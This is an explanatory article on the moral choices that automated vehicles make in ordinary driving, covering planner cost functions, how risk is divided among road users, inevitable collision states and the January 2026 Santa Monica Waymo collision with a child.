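# Moral choices that automated vehicles make in normal operation, without any technical failure

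## What does an automated vehicle decide while it drives?

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose software does all the driving, at least on some roads and in some conditions, with no human watching. Thousands now work as taxis in American cities. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, put Waymo's fleet at roughly 4,000 cars. The software sets the car's speed, the distance it keeps from others and when it pulls out. Each choice makes a collision slightly more or less likely, and the person who would get hurt is not always the one who gains from arriving sooner.

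Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, argued that these settings are moral decisions. He wrote in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2014) that driving at a reasonable speed involves some risk even with "failure-free hardware and perfect sensing". A loaded truck at 100 km/h needs eight seconds to stop, and nobody can predict what the surrounding traffic will do for that long. So the vehicle must continually decide how much risk is acceptable and how to divide that risk among the people it affects. Automated vehicles were still prototypes when Goodall wrote this. Google's test cars had covered about 435,000 miles by April 2013, under the close supervision of test drivers, according to his companion paper, *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2014). Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) counts more than 200 million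 miles, excluding supervised driving.

The supervision matters to the argument. The usual scale of driving automation, which SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out, runs from level 0 to level 5. Up to level 2 the technology supports a person who is still driving. From level 3 the system performs the complete driving task, crash avoidance included, though a level 3 car may still ask a person to take over after some warning. A level 4 car needs no such person as long as it stays within the roads and conditions its makers designed it for, and a level 5 car has no such limits. Waymo classes its cars as level 4. (Goodall used an older American government scale that stopped at 4.)

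When a person sits in the driving seat, the software can leave awkward choices to them. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, showed 18 experts a video of an automated car stuck behind a cyclist on a road with a double yellow line, with its passenger at risk of missing a meeting. Five of the experts expected the human to take the controls and overtake. If nobody is there to take over, the software alone decides what to do about the cyclist, so only vehicles without a human supervising them raise Goodall's question in full.

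### One planning cycle

Suppose a driverless car comes up behind a cyclist riding at 20 km/h on a two-lane road with a limit of 50 km/h, and a van is approaching in the other lane. In *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, Kapse (2026) lists the five stages that a car with the traditional design would go through: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control.

Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) supply raw data. Perception software turns the data into a list of objects with their positions and speeds, such as a cyclist 25 metres ahead or an approaching van 120 metres away.

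The next stage forecasts where every road user will be over the following few seconds. The simplest method assumes that they all keep their present speed and direction. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner that uses this method. It was the core of the winning entry in that year's nuPlan challenge, a contest on simulations built from recorded traffic. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner that uses a neural network instead. The network predicts a most likely path for each road user, with a spread of probability around it to allow for deviations, such as a cyclist swerving round a pothole. A wider spread raises the estimated risk of passing close to that road user.

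Next, software called the planner compares possible trajectories several times a second and picks one. A trajectory is a path together with the speed at each point. The planner of Dauner and colleagues generates fifteen trajectories, each covering four seconds, by combining five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three positions in the lane (the centre line and a metre to either side). It simulates how the car would move if it tried to follow each trajectory, scores each one and selects the best. If even the best would lead to a collision within two seconds, the planner brakes hard instead. In the researchers' tests, the whole process took about 91 milliseconds.

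In the common scheme that *RACP* (2024) follows, the car carries out only the first step of the winning trajectory, then repeats the whole process with fresh observations. At ten cycles a second, it makes 36,000 selections in an hour of driving, most of which have an obvious winner. Because the car selects again every cycle, there is no single moment at which it "decides to overtake". A trajectory that edges to the left wins one cycle and a similar one wins the next, but if the van turns out to be faster than forecast, a trajectory that drops back behind the cyclist can win the cycle after that.

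### What the score trades

The planner ranks the trajectories with a formula called the cost function and chooses the one with the lowest cost. According to Geisslinger and colleagues, such a function generally weighs safety, mobility (getting there quickly) and comfort against each other. Safety and mobility conflict directly, since lower speeds are mostly safer. One of the experts in the interview study pointed out that putting zero risk first could mean not moving at all.

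A recent planner shows how the weighing works in practice. Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, take proposals from two planners, one of them the fifteen-trajectory planner above and the other a learned one. They first discard any proposal that leads to a collision within two seconds for which the car would be at fault. The survivors get marks between 0 and 1, and higher is better; the planner puts a minus sign in front of the total to turn it into a cost. Part of the total is a gate, a set of marks for collisions, for leaving the drivable area and for driving against traffic, which multiply everything else, so that a zero on any of them makes the total zero. Another multiplier marks down trajectories that barely move. The rest is a weighted average:

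$$S = \frac{7 \cdot \text{time to collision} + 5 \cdot \text{progress} + 2 \cdot \text{comfort}}{14}$$

Time to collision here means how long the car would take to hit something if it kept its speed and direction. A time of three seconds or more gets the maximum score.

The cyclist example assumes that both options pass the gate without a penalty, which for overtaking means the car spends only a short stretch in the oncoming lane. Staying behind gets full marks for time to collision and comfort but 0.6 for progress. Overtaking gets full marks for progress, 0.9 for comfort and 0.7 for time to collision, because at the tightest point the car is 2.1 seconds from hitting something. The marks are invented, but both sets of weights in the table are real. *PlanWAM* (2026) gives the second set, 5, 5 and 2, for NAVSIM, a benchmark for comparing planners.

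| | Time to collision | Progress | Comfort | Total with weights 7, 5, 2 | Total with weights 5, 5, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | **0.857** | 0.833 |
| Overtake | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.836 | **0.858** |

The car waits with the first set of weights and pulls out with the second. The road, the cyclist and the van are the same in both columns, and the only difference is a number that an engineer chose. The benchmark computes its marks somewhat differently, so this example doesn't predict how any particular car would behave. Le Large and colleagues explain that they gave time to collision a weight of 7 because it is the most immediate safety signal available when the planner does its scoring. That is a sensible reason to give it the largest weight, but it doesn't explain why the weight should be 7 rather than 5 or 12.

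*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) simulates an automated car driving behind a cyclist. With a standard controller, the car stayed behind the cyclist and reached its goal in 35 seconds. Another simulation added a monitor that tracked how well the car was serving its occupant, the cyclist and the authority that makes the road rules. After 11.5 seconds the occupant's score fell below a threshold, and the monitor triggered a new plan. The car briefly crossed into the other lane, passed the cyclist and arrived in 18 seconds. Waiting behind the cyclist did not suit the cyclist for long either, because the model assumes that a cyclist's comfort falls when a car has spent more than five seconds less than eight metres away. This assumption comes from field studies in which close following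 made cyclists uneasy.

### Risk, and who carries it

Time to collision only approximates danger, because it leaves out how bad the collision would be. From here on, risk means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm expected from it. Geisslinger and colleagues rate harm from 0 (nobody hurt) to 1 (the worst injury). On that scale, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision with harm 0.1 is the same risk as a 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision with harm 1.

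A collision can harm one party much more than the other. The harm estimate depends on how much the crash changes each party's speed, which depends on their masses. If a 1,500 kg car doing 50 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist doing 20 km/h who weighs 95 kg with the bicycle, the formula gives a speed change of about 28 km/h for the cyclist and less than 2 km/h for the car. The cyclist therefore bears nearly all the risk, although the probability of the collision is the same for both.

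The choice of trajectory is therefore a risk allocation, meaning that it divides risk among the people on the road. If the car stays in its lane to pass the cyclist, it passes close, and the cyclist carries most of the risk. If it passes half a metre further out, the cyclist is safer, but the people in the van and the car's own passengers are a little less safe. Staying behind the cyclist keeps everyone's risk low for the moment but delays the passengers.

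A cost function allocates risk even if nobody designed it to. The collision mark in Mosaic measures how far the outlines of the two parties overlap, as a share of the car's own outline. A bicycle with its rider covers roughly an eighth of the area of a car, so a complete overlap with a cyclist would still leave a mark of about 0.88, while a complete overlap with another car would reduce it to 0. The planner does still account for cyclists through a separate two-second check, and Mosaic is a research system built for a benchmark. But the formula penalizes hitting a cyclist less than hitting a car, probably for geometric convenience.

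### Who is deciding

"The vehicle decides" is shorthand for a planner applying logic that people wrote or trained beforehand. In Goodall's original chapter, the vehicle "(or the programmer in advance)" must decide how much risk to accept, and the companion paper refers to "logic developed and coded months or years ago". *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023) goes further, rejecting the idea that a machine should simulate moral reasoning at all and proposing an approach that does not place such reasoning in the vehicle. The cyclist example does not depend on which view is right. The engineers had already settled what the car would do about cyclists in her position, although they knew nothing about her in particular.

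In learned systems, it is harder to point to the place where they settled it. End-to-end systems merge the five stages into one neural network that turns sensor data directly into steering and braking. Waymo's design lies between this and a system with separate stages. The company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large learned model that predicts what others will do and generates the trajectories, and a separate onboard layer that checks them before the car acts. Waymo trains the model partly in simulation, using rewards and penalties. It tunes another model, the Critic, to flag unwanted driving, from breaches of traffic law to uncomfortable braking. Such a system need not have a 7 or a 5 in its code, but somebody chose what earns a reward and how large the penalty for a close pass should be, and those choices serve the same purpose as the weights in Mosaic.

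### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Much of the public discussion of automated vehicles has been about crashes that can no longer be avoided, the subject of Goodall's companion paper. In its main example, an automated car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can go off the bridge, hit the bus head-on, or try to squeeze past, which works only in the unlikely event that the bus swings back in time. Roboticists use the term "inevitable collision state" for a situation in which every possible manoeuvre ends in a collision, so the only remaining decision is which harm to cause and to whom.

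When the vehicle is behind the cyclist, very probably nobody will get hurt, whichever trajectory it chooses. It still has to choose which small risks to accept, and for whom, in exchange for saving a few seconds and a smoother ride. This choice comes up on every trip, so even someone who thinks the bus on the bridge is too far-fetched to plan for needs a way to make it. Critics have also objected, however, to calling such routine choices moral.

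When the planner of Geisslinger and colleagues can find a collision-free trajectory that keeps risk below a set maximum, it scores trajectories by the sum of risk, comfort and mobility. When it can find none, it considers only risk. It therefore trades safety against travel time in ordinary driving but not in an emergency. Its designers share the view of a European Commission expert group that crash dilemmas are a limit case of managing risk, which would make everyday driving the general problem and the bridge dilemma a special case of it.

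The best-known crash dilemma is the trolley case, which goes back to a 1967 paper by the philosopher Philippa Foot. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The case differs from driving mainly in that every option is certain to harm someone.

Philosophers use the trolley problem to distinguish two kinds of moral theory. Under consequentialism, whether an action is right depends only on its outcomes. Utilitarianism, its most familiar version, favours the greatest total benefit, and so weighs five deaths against one. Deontological theories are based on duties, rights or rules, and may forbid killing one person even to save five. Many people's reactions follow neither kind of theory consistently. Goodall notes that people respond differently when saving the five means pushing a person onto the track instead of throwing a switch,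 although the number of deaths is the same.

Goodall thinks that both kinds of theory appeal to engineers because computers are good at following rules and maximising functions. Mosaic does some of each. Its gate works like a prohibition, because no amount of progress can make up for a trajectory that runs too far against the traffic. The weighted average contains no prohibitions, so enough progress can outweigh a shorter time to collision.

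## Why would a vehicle with perfect sensing and no faults still crash?

Goodall's argument depends on some risk remaining however good the vehicle becomes. If engineers could remove all of it, the vehicle's planner would have no risk to divide among people, and its weights would only trade speed against comfort. Two of the nine objections Goodall answers are against this assumption. One is that automated vehicles will never, or hardly ever, crash, and the other is that they will never hit one another.

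### Three kinds of traffic

Goodall answers the "never crash" objection by asking how good the vehicle is and who else is on the road.

Crashes caused by ordinary flaws do little to support Goodall's argument, because someone who expects engineers to fix the flaws can treat those crashes as a problem of quality rather than ethics. Hardware breaks, software has bugs, perception software misreads objects, and planners draw wrong conclusions from correct information. A car may, for example, recognise a pedestrian at the kerb and still misjudge whether she is about to step off it.

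Even a perfect vehicle can crash when it shares the road with human drivers. It can avoid anything that stands still, but it can't predict with certainty what the drivers around it will do next, and a passenger car travelling at 100 km/h needs three seconds to stop. In a companion paper, Goodall describes an automated car at a red light with queued vehicles on every side and a distracted truck driver approaching from behind. The car has complete information about its surroundings and reacts almost instantly, but the queued vehicles leave it no room to move out of the way.

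Something close to this happened in Atlanta in September 2026, when another car moved into a left-turn lane and ran into the back of a Waymo stopped at a red light, according to the company's report to the regulator, which appears in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. A passenger in the Waymo alleged moderate injuries. In Los Angeles that month, a speeding SUV crossed three lanes of traffic and struck a Waymo that was already slowing to yield to it (another entry in The Machine Record). Waymo wrote both accounts, but better software in a stationary car can do little to prevent a moving car from hitting it from behind. Other road users can also end up in an automated car's path without choosing to. In Dallas in August, police said, a car hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died (CBS News, *Man dies after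 being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026).

Goodall's last case is a road on which every vehicle is automated and perfect. These vehicles could predict one another's movements and coordinate by radio, but they would still meet animals, pedestrians and cyclists. In the United States in 2000, 256,000 crashes involved animals, 73,000 involved pedestrians and 51,000 involved cyclists. Human drivers were at the wheel in those crashes, so the figures don't show how many would remain with automated vehicles. Goodall accepts that a sophisticated automated vehicle would do better, but the argument requires only that some crashes would remain.

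The objection that perfect automated vehicles would never hit one another is stronger than Goodall's reply suggests. *Will the Driver Seat Ever Be Empty?* (Fraichard, 2014) describes a modest guarantee called passive motion safety, which means that if a collision happens, the vehicle will already be at rest. If everything that moves on a road kept to this rule, there would be no collisions, because two stationary objects cannot run into each other.

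Goodall answers that nobody will drive in such a world soon. Even if every new car sold in the United States were fully automated, replacing 90% of the fleet would take 30 years. A road reserved for automated vehicles would still have debris, wildlife and bad weather. A single deer would break Fraichard's condition, since deer don't follow the rule, and a car that swerves to miss the deer may hit the automated car in the next lane.

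### Inevitable collision states

Goodall takes the technical support for his premise from robotics, in particular from the inevitable collision state, where no manoeuvre can prevent a crash. Fraichard and Asama (2004), in *Inevitable collision states*, introduced the concept. The state includes the robot's speed as well as its position. Fraichard's later paper writes the definition like this, where $\pi(s,t)$ is the state that the robot reaches at time $t$ if it starts in state $s$ and follows trajectory $\pi$:

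$$s \text{ is an inevitable collision state} \iff \text{for every } \pi \text{ there is a } t \geq 0 \text{ at which } \pi(s,t) \text{ is in collision}$$

Fraichard illustrates the idea with a trash compactor, in which one plate moves steadily towards another with a small robot between them. Suppose the moving plate will reach the robot in 4 seconds, the nearest way out is 3 metres away, and the robot's top speed is 1 metre per second. Getting out takes 3 seconds, so the robot has 1 second to decide what to do. After that it is in an inevitable collision state, even though the plate won't touch it for almost another 3 seconds.

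Obstacles also have to be considered together. A car can avoid an opening door by moving left, or an oncoming van by keeping right, but if the door opens just as the van arrives, the car may be unable to avoid both. Fraichard proves more generally that several obstacles together can create inevitable collision states that none of them would create alone.

A textbook section by the roboticist Steven LaValle, *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a vehicle that can no longer avoid a large wall because it is two metres away and travelling towards it at 100 km/h. At low speeds the region of inevitable collision is hardly larger than the obstacle, but it becomes much larger as the vehicle goes faster.

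### What a guarantee would require

A planner that always stayed out of inevitable collision states would never crash, but to do this it would need to know where everything around it is going to be. Roboticists have built planners that provably avoid collisions when given complete knowledge of the future, which a car on a public road doesn't have. *Achievable safety of driverless ground vehicles* (Benenson, Fraichard and Parent, 2008) concludes that the usual notion of safety does not apply to a vehicle that relies on its own sensors among fixed and moving obstacles, because the sensors give only partial and uncertain knowledge. Even a flawless camera can't see a child behind a parked van, and if it could, it still couldn't record what she will do in the next two seconds.

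Fraichard reviews ways to fill this gap. A planner can predict a single path for each road user, as the simplest forecasts in the previous section do. Any guarantee then holds only while the prediction is correct, and predictions become less accurate the further ahead they reach.

A planner can allow for everything that each road user might physically do. In principle, this could guarantee safety, but the area that a road user could reach keeps growing with time until it covers the whole road. Every state then counts as an inevitable collision state, and the planner finds no safe trajectory. On an ordinary two-lane road, a van due to pass 1.5 metres to the side of a car could swerve hard and cover that distance in about 0.8 seconds. A car programmed to rule out this risk could never meet oncoming traffic, and stopping wouldn't help, since the van could hit a stationary car too.

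Roboticists call the result the freezing robot problem. *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* found that in a crowd there are so many inevitable collision states that the robot "has to stop and wait in too many situations". Better forecasting helps. The paper's method allows for the possibility that other people react to the robot, so the robot doesn't have to assume that everyone will walk straight into it. Even with better forecasting, though, it has to accept some probability of a collision to avoid freezing.

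Goodall gives two driving examples of the same problem. A car that literally obeyed a rule against letting any human come to harm might never shift into gear, because leaving the driveway carries some risk. The second example is the "flying pass", in which a driver races towards a stopped queue and moves into a turning lane at the last moment. To a car's sensors, this looks the same as the start of a rear-end collision. Virginia Tech researchers who recorded ordinary drivers had to study video of the drivers' faces for signs of alarm to tell such manoeuvres from near crashes. To guarantee its safety, a vehicle would have to dodge many flying passes every day, which Goodall calls both impractical and dangerous.

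### Accepting a probability

The remaining option is to forecast with probabilities. Bautin, Martinez-Gomez and Fraichard (2010), in *Inevitable Collision States: a Probabilistic Perspective*, reworked the concept so that a state is no longer simply safe or doomed. For each trajectory available to the robot, their method estimates the probability of a collision. The lowest of these probabilities becomes the probability that the state is an inevitable collision state, as the slides for their paper set out:

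$$P(s) = \min_{u}\, P(\text{collision} \mid s, u)$$

Here $u$ ranges over the trajectories the robot could follow from state $s$. Suppose a car's collision probability is 0.3 if it carries on, 0.1 if it swerves and 0.02 if it brakes. The state then scores 0.02, because that is the lowest probability the car can still achieve.

This gets the robot moving again but gives up the guarantee. As Fraichard says, a planner that uses probabilities can only minimise the risk of a collision. It also needs a limit that the original concept did not need, which is the collision probability above which the car slows down or changes course. If the limit is zero, the car freezes, and with any higher limit it will sometimes crash, given enough driving. A person has to choose the limit, directly or through the weights in a cost function, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. This argument is the strongest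 support from robotics for Goodall's premise, because it assumes no fault anywhere in the vehicle.

Fraichard was unhappy with this outcome because he doubted that people would trust their lives to a car that could only promise to minimise risk. He preferred a weaker guarantee to none, such as passive motion safety, which ensures that the car will be stationary if a collision occurs. This is feasible because the planner has to look ahead only as far as the car needs to brake to a halt, and over a few seconds it can still allow for everything that others might do. A stronger version also leaves the other party enough time to stop or get out of the way. Neither version protects the people in a stationary car from a truck, and both require the car to drive more slowly.

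### A child 12 metres ahead

The price is easiest to see in an example. A car is driving down a street with parked vehicles on one side and oncoming traffic on the other, so it has no room to swerve. A child steps out from between two parked vehicles, 12 metres ahead. The car starts to brake after 0.2 seconds and then slows by 7 metres per second every second, which is hard braking on a dry road. The distance it needs to stop is

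$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is its speed, $t$ the delay and $a$ the braking rate. At 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second, it covers 2.2 metres before the brakes act and 8.8 metres while braking. It stops after 11 metres, with one metre to spare. At 50 km/h it would need 16.6 metres, so it hits the child.

| Speed before braking | Distance needed to stop | Speed on reaching the child |
|---|---|---|
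| 30 km/h | 6.6 m | stops in time |
| 40 km/h | 11.0 m | stops in time |
| 45 km/h | 13.7 m | 17 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 16.6 m | 29 km/h |
| 60 km/h | 23.2 m | 45 km/h |

A car driving at 40 km/h narrowly misses the child, but one driving at 50 km/h hits the child at 29 km/h. Even if the faster car reacted instantly, it would still hit the child at 18 km/h.

A third of a second before the child appeared, the car, travelling at 50 km/h, passed the last point at which it could have stopped in time. It was therefore in an inevitable collision state before its sensors could detect her. Once she was visible, the planner could only brake as hard as possible, as almost any planner would have done. The speed it had chosen earlier, when the street looked empty, determined the outcome. Driving at 40 km/h instead of 50 adds 3.6 seconds over 200 metres of parked cars.

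At 40 km/h, the car could have stopped for a child who stepped out at the assumed distance of 12 metres, but a child can step out closer than that. To stop for one who appears 3 metres ahead, the car would have to drive at no more than 19 km/h, and for one who appears 1 metre ahead, at about 9 km/h. At 9 km/h, the 200 metres take 80 seconds instead of 14. The planner has to select a speed between 9 and 50 km/h, and at most speeds in that range a child could step out too close for the car to stop.

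### Santa Monica, January 2026

A collision of this kind took place at about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The fullest account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents. The car had dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left, and was driving north at 17 mph (27 km/h). Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. Santa Monica police said she had entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi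 hits a child near a school* (2026).

Waymo reported no malfunction. In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the company wrote that its system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h). If the model is right, the Waymo car hit her with less than a fifth of the energy that a human-driven car would have had.

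The comparison starts with a human driver in the situation the car was already in, apparently travelling at the same speed. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, objected to that starting point in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), arguing that a careful human would have driven differently amid the chaos of a school drop-off, or taken another route, and so would never have needed the panic stop. He pointed out that old drivers have much better safety records than young ones, despite slower reflexes. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, asked Waymo to release its video, which would show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

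Waymo's own figures give Koopman's point some support. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount with every metre. For the Waymo car, it fell by at least 17² − 6² = 253 before the car reached the girl. At 15 mph, the square of the speed is only 15² = 225, so a car with the same braking, delay and distance would have stopped before touching her. This shows that a difference of 2 mph could matter, but it doesn't prove that driving at 15 mph would have prevented the collision, because a slower car would have been somewhere else when she ran out.

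The law did not require the lower speed at the point of impact, where the limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. Santa Monica Next, a local outlet, inferred in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* that the car had probably been speeding moments before. That is possible, but the NTSB has not said so, and the inference is weak because a car that left the zone at exactly 15 mph could have accelerated gently to 17 mph by the time the girl appeared.

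The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened its own investigation on 28 January, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. According to its opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency would examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby. That question is mainly about how the software drove before there was anyone to brake for. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released its preliminary findings in March, and neither agency appears to have published a conclusion since.

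## Which choices in ordinary driving are moral ones?

A climber who sets out alone accepts risks that no skill can remove, and nobody else has much reason to complain. On a road, the risk falls on other people too. In numbered steps, Goodall's argument runs roughly like this:

1. However good the vehicle is, some risk of a collision remains.
2. The choice of trajectory affects how large that risk is and who bears it.
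3. Imposing a risk on other people needs a justification.
4. The choice of trajectory therefore needs a justification that takes those people into account, which makes it a moral choice.

The claim that some risk remains is well supported in robotics, since no planner can know what everyone nearby is about to do. The claim about trajectories has exceptions, such as on an empty motorway at night, where a car can change lanes a hundred metres earlier or later without endangering anyone else, and the choice affects only comfort. When other people are close by, different trajectories nearly always carry different risks for them.

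Some moral choices in driving are easy because people's interests don't conflict. Suryana and colleagues point out that the usual benchmark scenarios for automated vehicles, such as another car cutting in or the car ahead braking, are ethically straightforward because everyone gains when the vehicle responds well. By Goodall's argument, braking for the car that cuts in is still a moral choice. Choices are harder when benefiting one person puts another at risk.

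A choice is "moral" in the modest sense used here if somebody would have a fair complaint had the engineers made it carelessly. The vehicle doesn't have to understand right and wrong, and nobody has to agonise over the decision. A critic may prefer to keep the word for deliberate choices about particular people, but the engineers would still owe the cyclist a reason for giving her one metre of room instead of one and a half.

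### Do very small risks need a justification?

The claim about justification is the easiest to doubt, because the risks are small. If a car passes a cyclist with 1.2 metres to spare instead of 1.5, the cyclist will almost certainly be fine. People impose small risks on each other all the time, by carrying a ladder down a busy street or going to work with a cold, and nobody asks them to justify it.

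Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher who works on the ethics of risk, starts instead from the premise that everyone has a moral right not to have risks imposed on them. If that right had no exceptions, nobody could drive, so Hansson allows society to override it when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. For example, vans put a cyclist in some danger, but they also deliver her shopping, and the rules that let drivers overtake her require them to leave her room.

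Hansson's condition that the exposed person must benefit is stricter than ordinary risk analysis, which accepts an option if its total benefits outweigh its total risks. Clinical trials use an even stricter standard, under which the benefits to each participant must outweigh the risks to that same participant. When a car overtakes a cyclist, ten seconds saved for four passengers might outweigh a tiny risk to her under ordinary risk analysis. The manoeuvre probably fails the clinical standard, because her only real benefit is that the car is no longer behind her. Hansson's test lies between these two. It suits automated driving because it applies to general practices, and engineers choose a general practice when they set a passing distance.

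A simpler way to allow everyday activities would be to set a cut-off, such as one in a million, below which a risk needs no justification. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* says that rights may lose their force at very small probabilities, but that nobody has proposed a credible cut-off.

One difficulty is that small risks add up. Suppose that passing a little closer causes one extra crash in every 100 million passes, which is a hundred times below the cut-off. A driver who overtakes five cyclists a day for fifty years makes about 91,000 passes. Her chance of ever causing one of the extra crashes is less than 1 in 1,000, and she will never notice the difference. But a fleet of automated cars that makes 10 billion such passes causes about 100 extra crashes.

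The risk also looks larger from the cyclist's point of view. If twenty cars a day pass her this closely for fifty years, that makes 365,000 passes. Her chance of being in one of the extra crashes is then about 1 in 270, even though the risk from each pass is far below the cut-off.

Using a cut-off also requires knowing whether a risk is above or below it. Hansson argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that people seldom know the exact probabilities in real decisions, and that those who treat them as known have chosen to simplify the problem. An engineer would need records of several hundred million passes to confirm a rate of one crash in 100 million.

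People also cannot dismiss a risk just because its effects would be undetectable. Hansson's slides *Seven Myths of Risk* compare increases of half a percentage point in the frequency of some harm. A rise from 0% to 0.5% is detectable, but a rise from 10% to 10.5% is not, although it harms just as many extra people. Cyclists already have many crashes with human drivers, so automated vehicles that passed them slightly closer could hurt some of them without a detectable change in the national figures.

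### One policy for a whole fleet

Scale is central to the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's case for studying everyday situations, such as crossings and left turns, instead of trolley cases. When software drives, "algorithms become policy", he wrote in *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars* (World Economic Forum, 2018). A human driver who can't see a crossing clearly slows down by feel, and her exact speed makes little difference to the total number of injuries. An engineer has to specify what "slow down" means, including how much to allow for a driver close behind who may not expect it. The whole fleet then follows that rule at every such crossing.

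Scale alone doesn't make the total harm worse. Ten million human drivers who pass cyclists slightly too closely injure as many people as an automated fleet that makes the same number of passes at the same distance. But a company can foresee the total and change it with a software update, while an individual driver can do neither. In this respect the company is more like the authority that sets a speed limit than like a driver.

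Today's fleets are small for this kind of calculation. If each of Waymo's roughly 4,000 cars overtook twenty cyclists a day, the fleet would make about 29 million passes a year, and there would be one extra crash every three or four years. Reaching 10 billion passes a year would take about 1.4 million cars.

Himmelreich also thinks such questions are more political than moral. People disagree deeply about how much mobility to give up for safety, so he looks for an arrangement they can accept despite the disagreement, and he objects to engineers settling the matter by themselves. His point is mainly about who should decide, and it does not refute Goodall's argument, because a legislature that decides how to divide risk among road users also owes them reasons.

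### Who gains and who bears the risk?

*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) distinguishes three roles in any decision about risk: the people exposed to it, the people who benefit and the people who decide. The analyst first assigns these roles, then looks for ethically problematic combinations of them, and finally examines individual risks and benefits, their distribution, rights and power. A passenger in a driverless taxi is exposed to risk but also benefits, and she chose to take the ride. A pedestrian beside the road is exposed to risk without having chosen it. The engineers decide and their employer benefits, but neither is exposed to the risk.

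The table applies these roles to six choices that a planner makes in ordinary traffic.

| Choice | Who gains | Who bears most of the added risk |
|---|---|---|
| Driving faster past parked cars | The passengers and the traffic behind | Anyone who steps out, such as a child |
| Passing closer to a cyclist | The passengers and oncoming traffic | The cyclist |
| Following the car ahead more closely | Mainly the traffic behind | The people in both cars |
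| Moving away from a truck in the next lane | The passengers and, slightly, the truck driver | The people in the vehicle on the other side |
| Driving on when a pedestrian may be about to cross | The passengers and the traffic behind | The pedestrian |
| Turning across traffic through a smaller gap | The passengers and the cars waiting behind | The people in the oncoming car and the passengers |

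In most rows, the people who benefit are not the ones who bear most of the risk. The clearest example is speed past parked cars, where going faster saves the passengers a few seconds but makes it harder to stop for a child who might step out.

Following distance is a less obvious moral choice. Cutting the gap from two seconds to one gains a passenger almost nothing, because she arrives only one second earlier. Other drivers gain most, because a full motorway lane carries nearly twice as many cars an hour with one-second gaps as with two-second gaps.

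The risk from following may also fall unevenly. In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, Goodall (2016) imagines a car that leaves a longer gap behind vehicles that do unusually heavy damage in a collision. Heavier vehicles generally do more damage, so over time the car would have disproportionately many of its crashes with smaller, cheaper cars. If mostly poorer people own those, the policy could look discriminatory, even though the engineers only wanted to improve safety. Goodall says the designers should defend such a policy in ethical terms, but he doesn't say it is wrong.

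At a crossing, the pedestrian wants to get across and the passengers want to keep moving. Training cars to yield as people do would avoid writing a rule for this, but it could build human drivers' prejudices into a whole fleet. Himmelreich's article for the World Economic Forum cites research in Portland, which found that twice as many cars drove past black pedestrians as past white ones before they could cross, and that the black pedestrians waited a third longer.

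Himmelreich sees another danger in American liability law, where damages depend partly on the income that a victim's dependents lose. A manufacturer that wanted to keep its expected payments equal across neighbourhoods would have a reason to make its cars drive more carefully in rich ones than in poor ones.

In simulations, when a car turns across traffic can depend on whose risk its planner counts. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that weighs risk against progress and lets the researchers choose whose risk goes into the cost function. In one scenario, the car has to turn left at a T-junction with other cars approaching. When the planner counted only the risk to its own car, the car turned before the next vehicle reached the junction. When it counted the risk to the other road users, alone or averaged with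 the risk to its own car, the car stopped and let that vehicle go first.

Two road users can face different risks even when a collision would hurt both equally, because one may be better able to predict what the other will do. A driver with an automated car in her blind spot doesn't know what it is about to do, even if the car has tracked her perfectly.

Across 683 simulated scenarios, an automated car that averaged its own risk with that of others faced 7.5 to 8.7% more risk than when it counted only its own, while the risk to each of the others fell by 8.4 to 22.3%. Total risk was highest when the car counted only the others' risk, because it then exposed itself to too much danger. The simulated drivers couldn't react to the car, and the researchers set by hand how well those drivers could predict it, so the percentages might be quite different on a real road. The left-turn result is more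 informative because the only thing that changed was whose risk the planner counted.

### A truck on one side and a small car on the other

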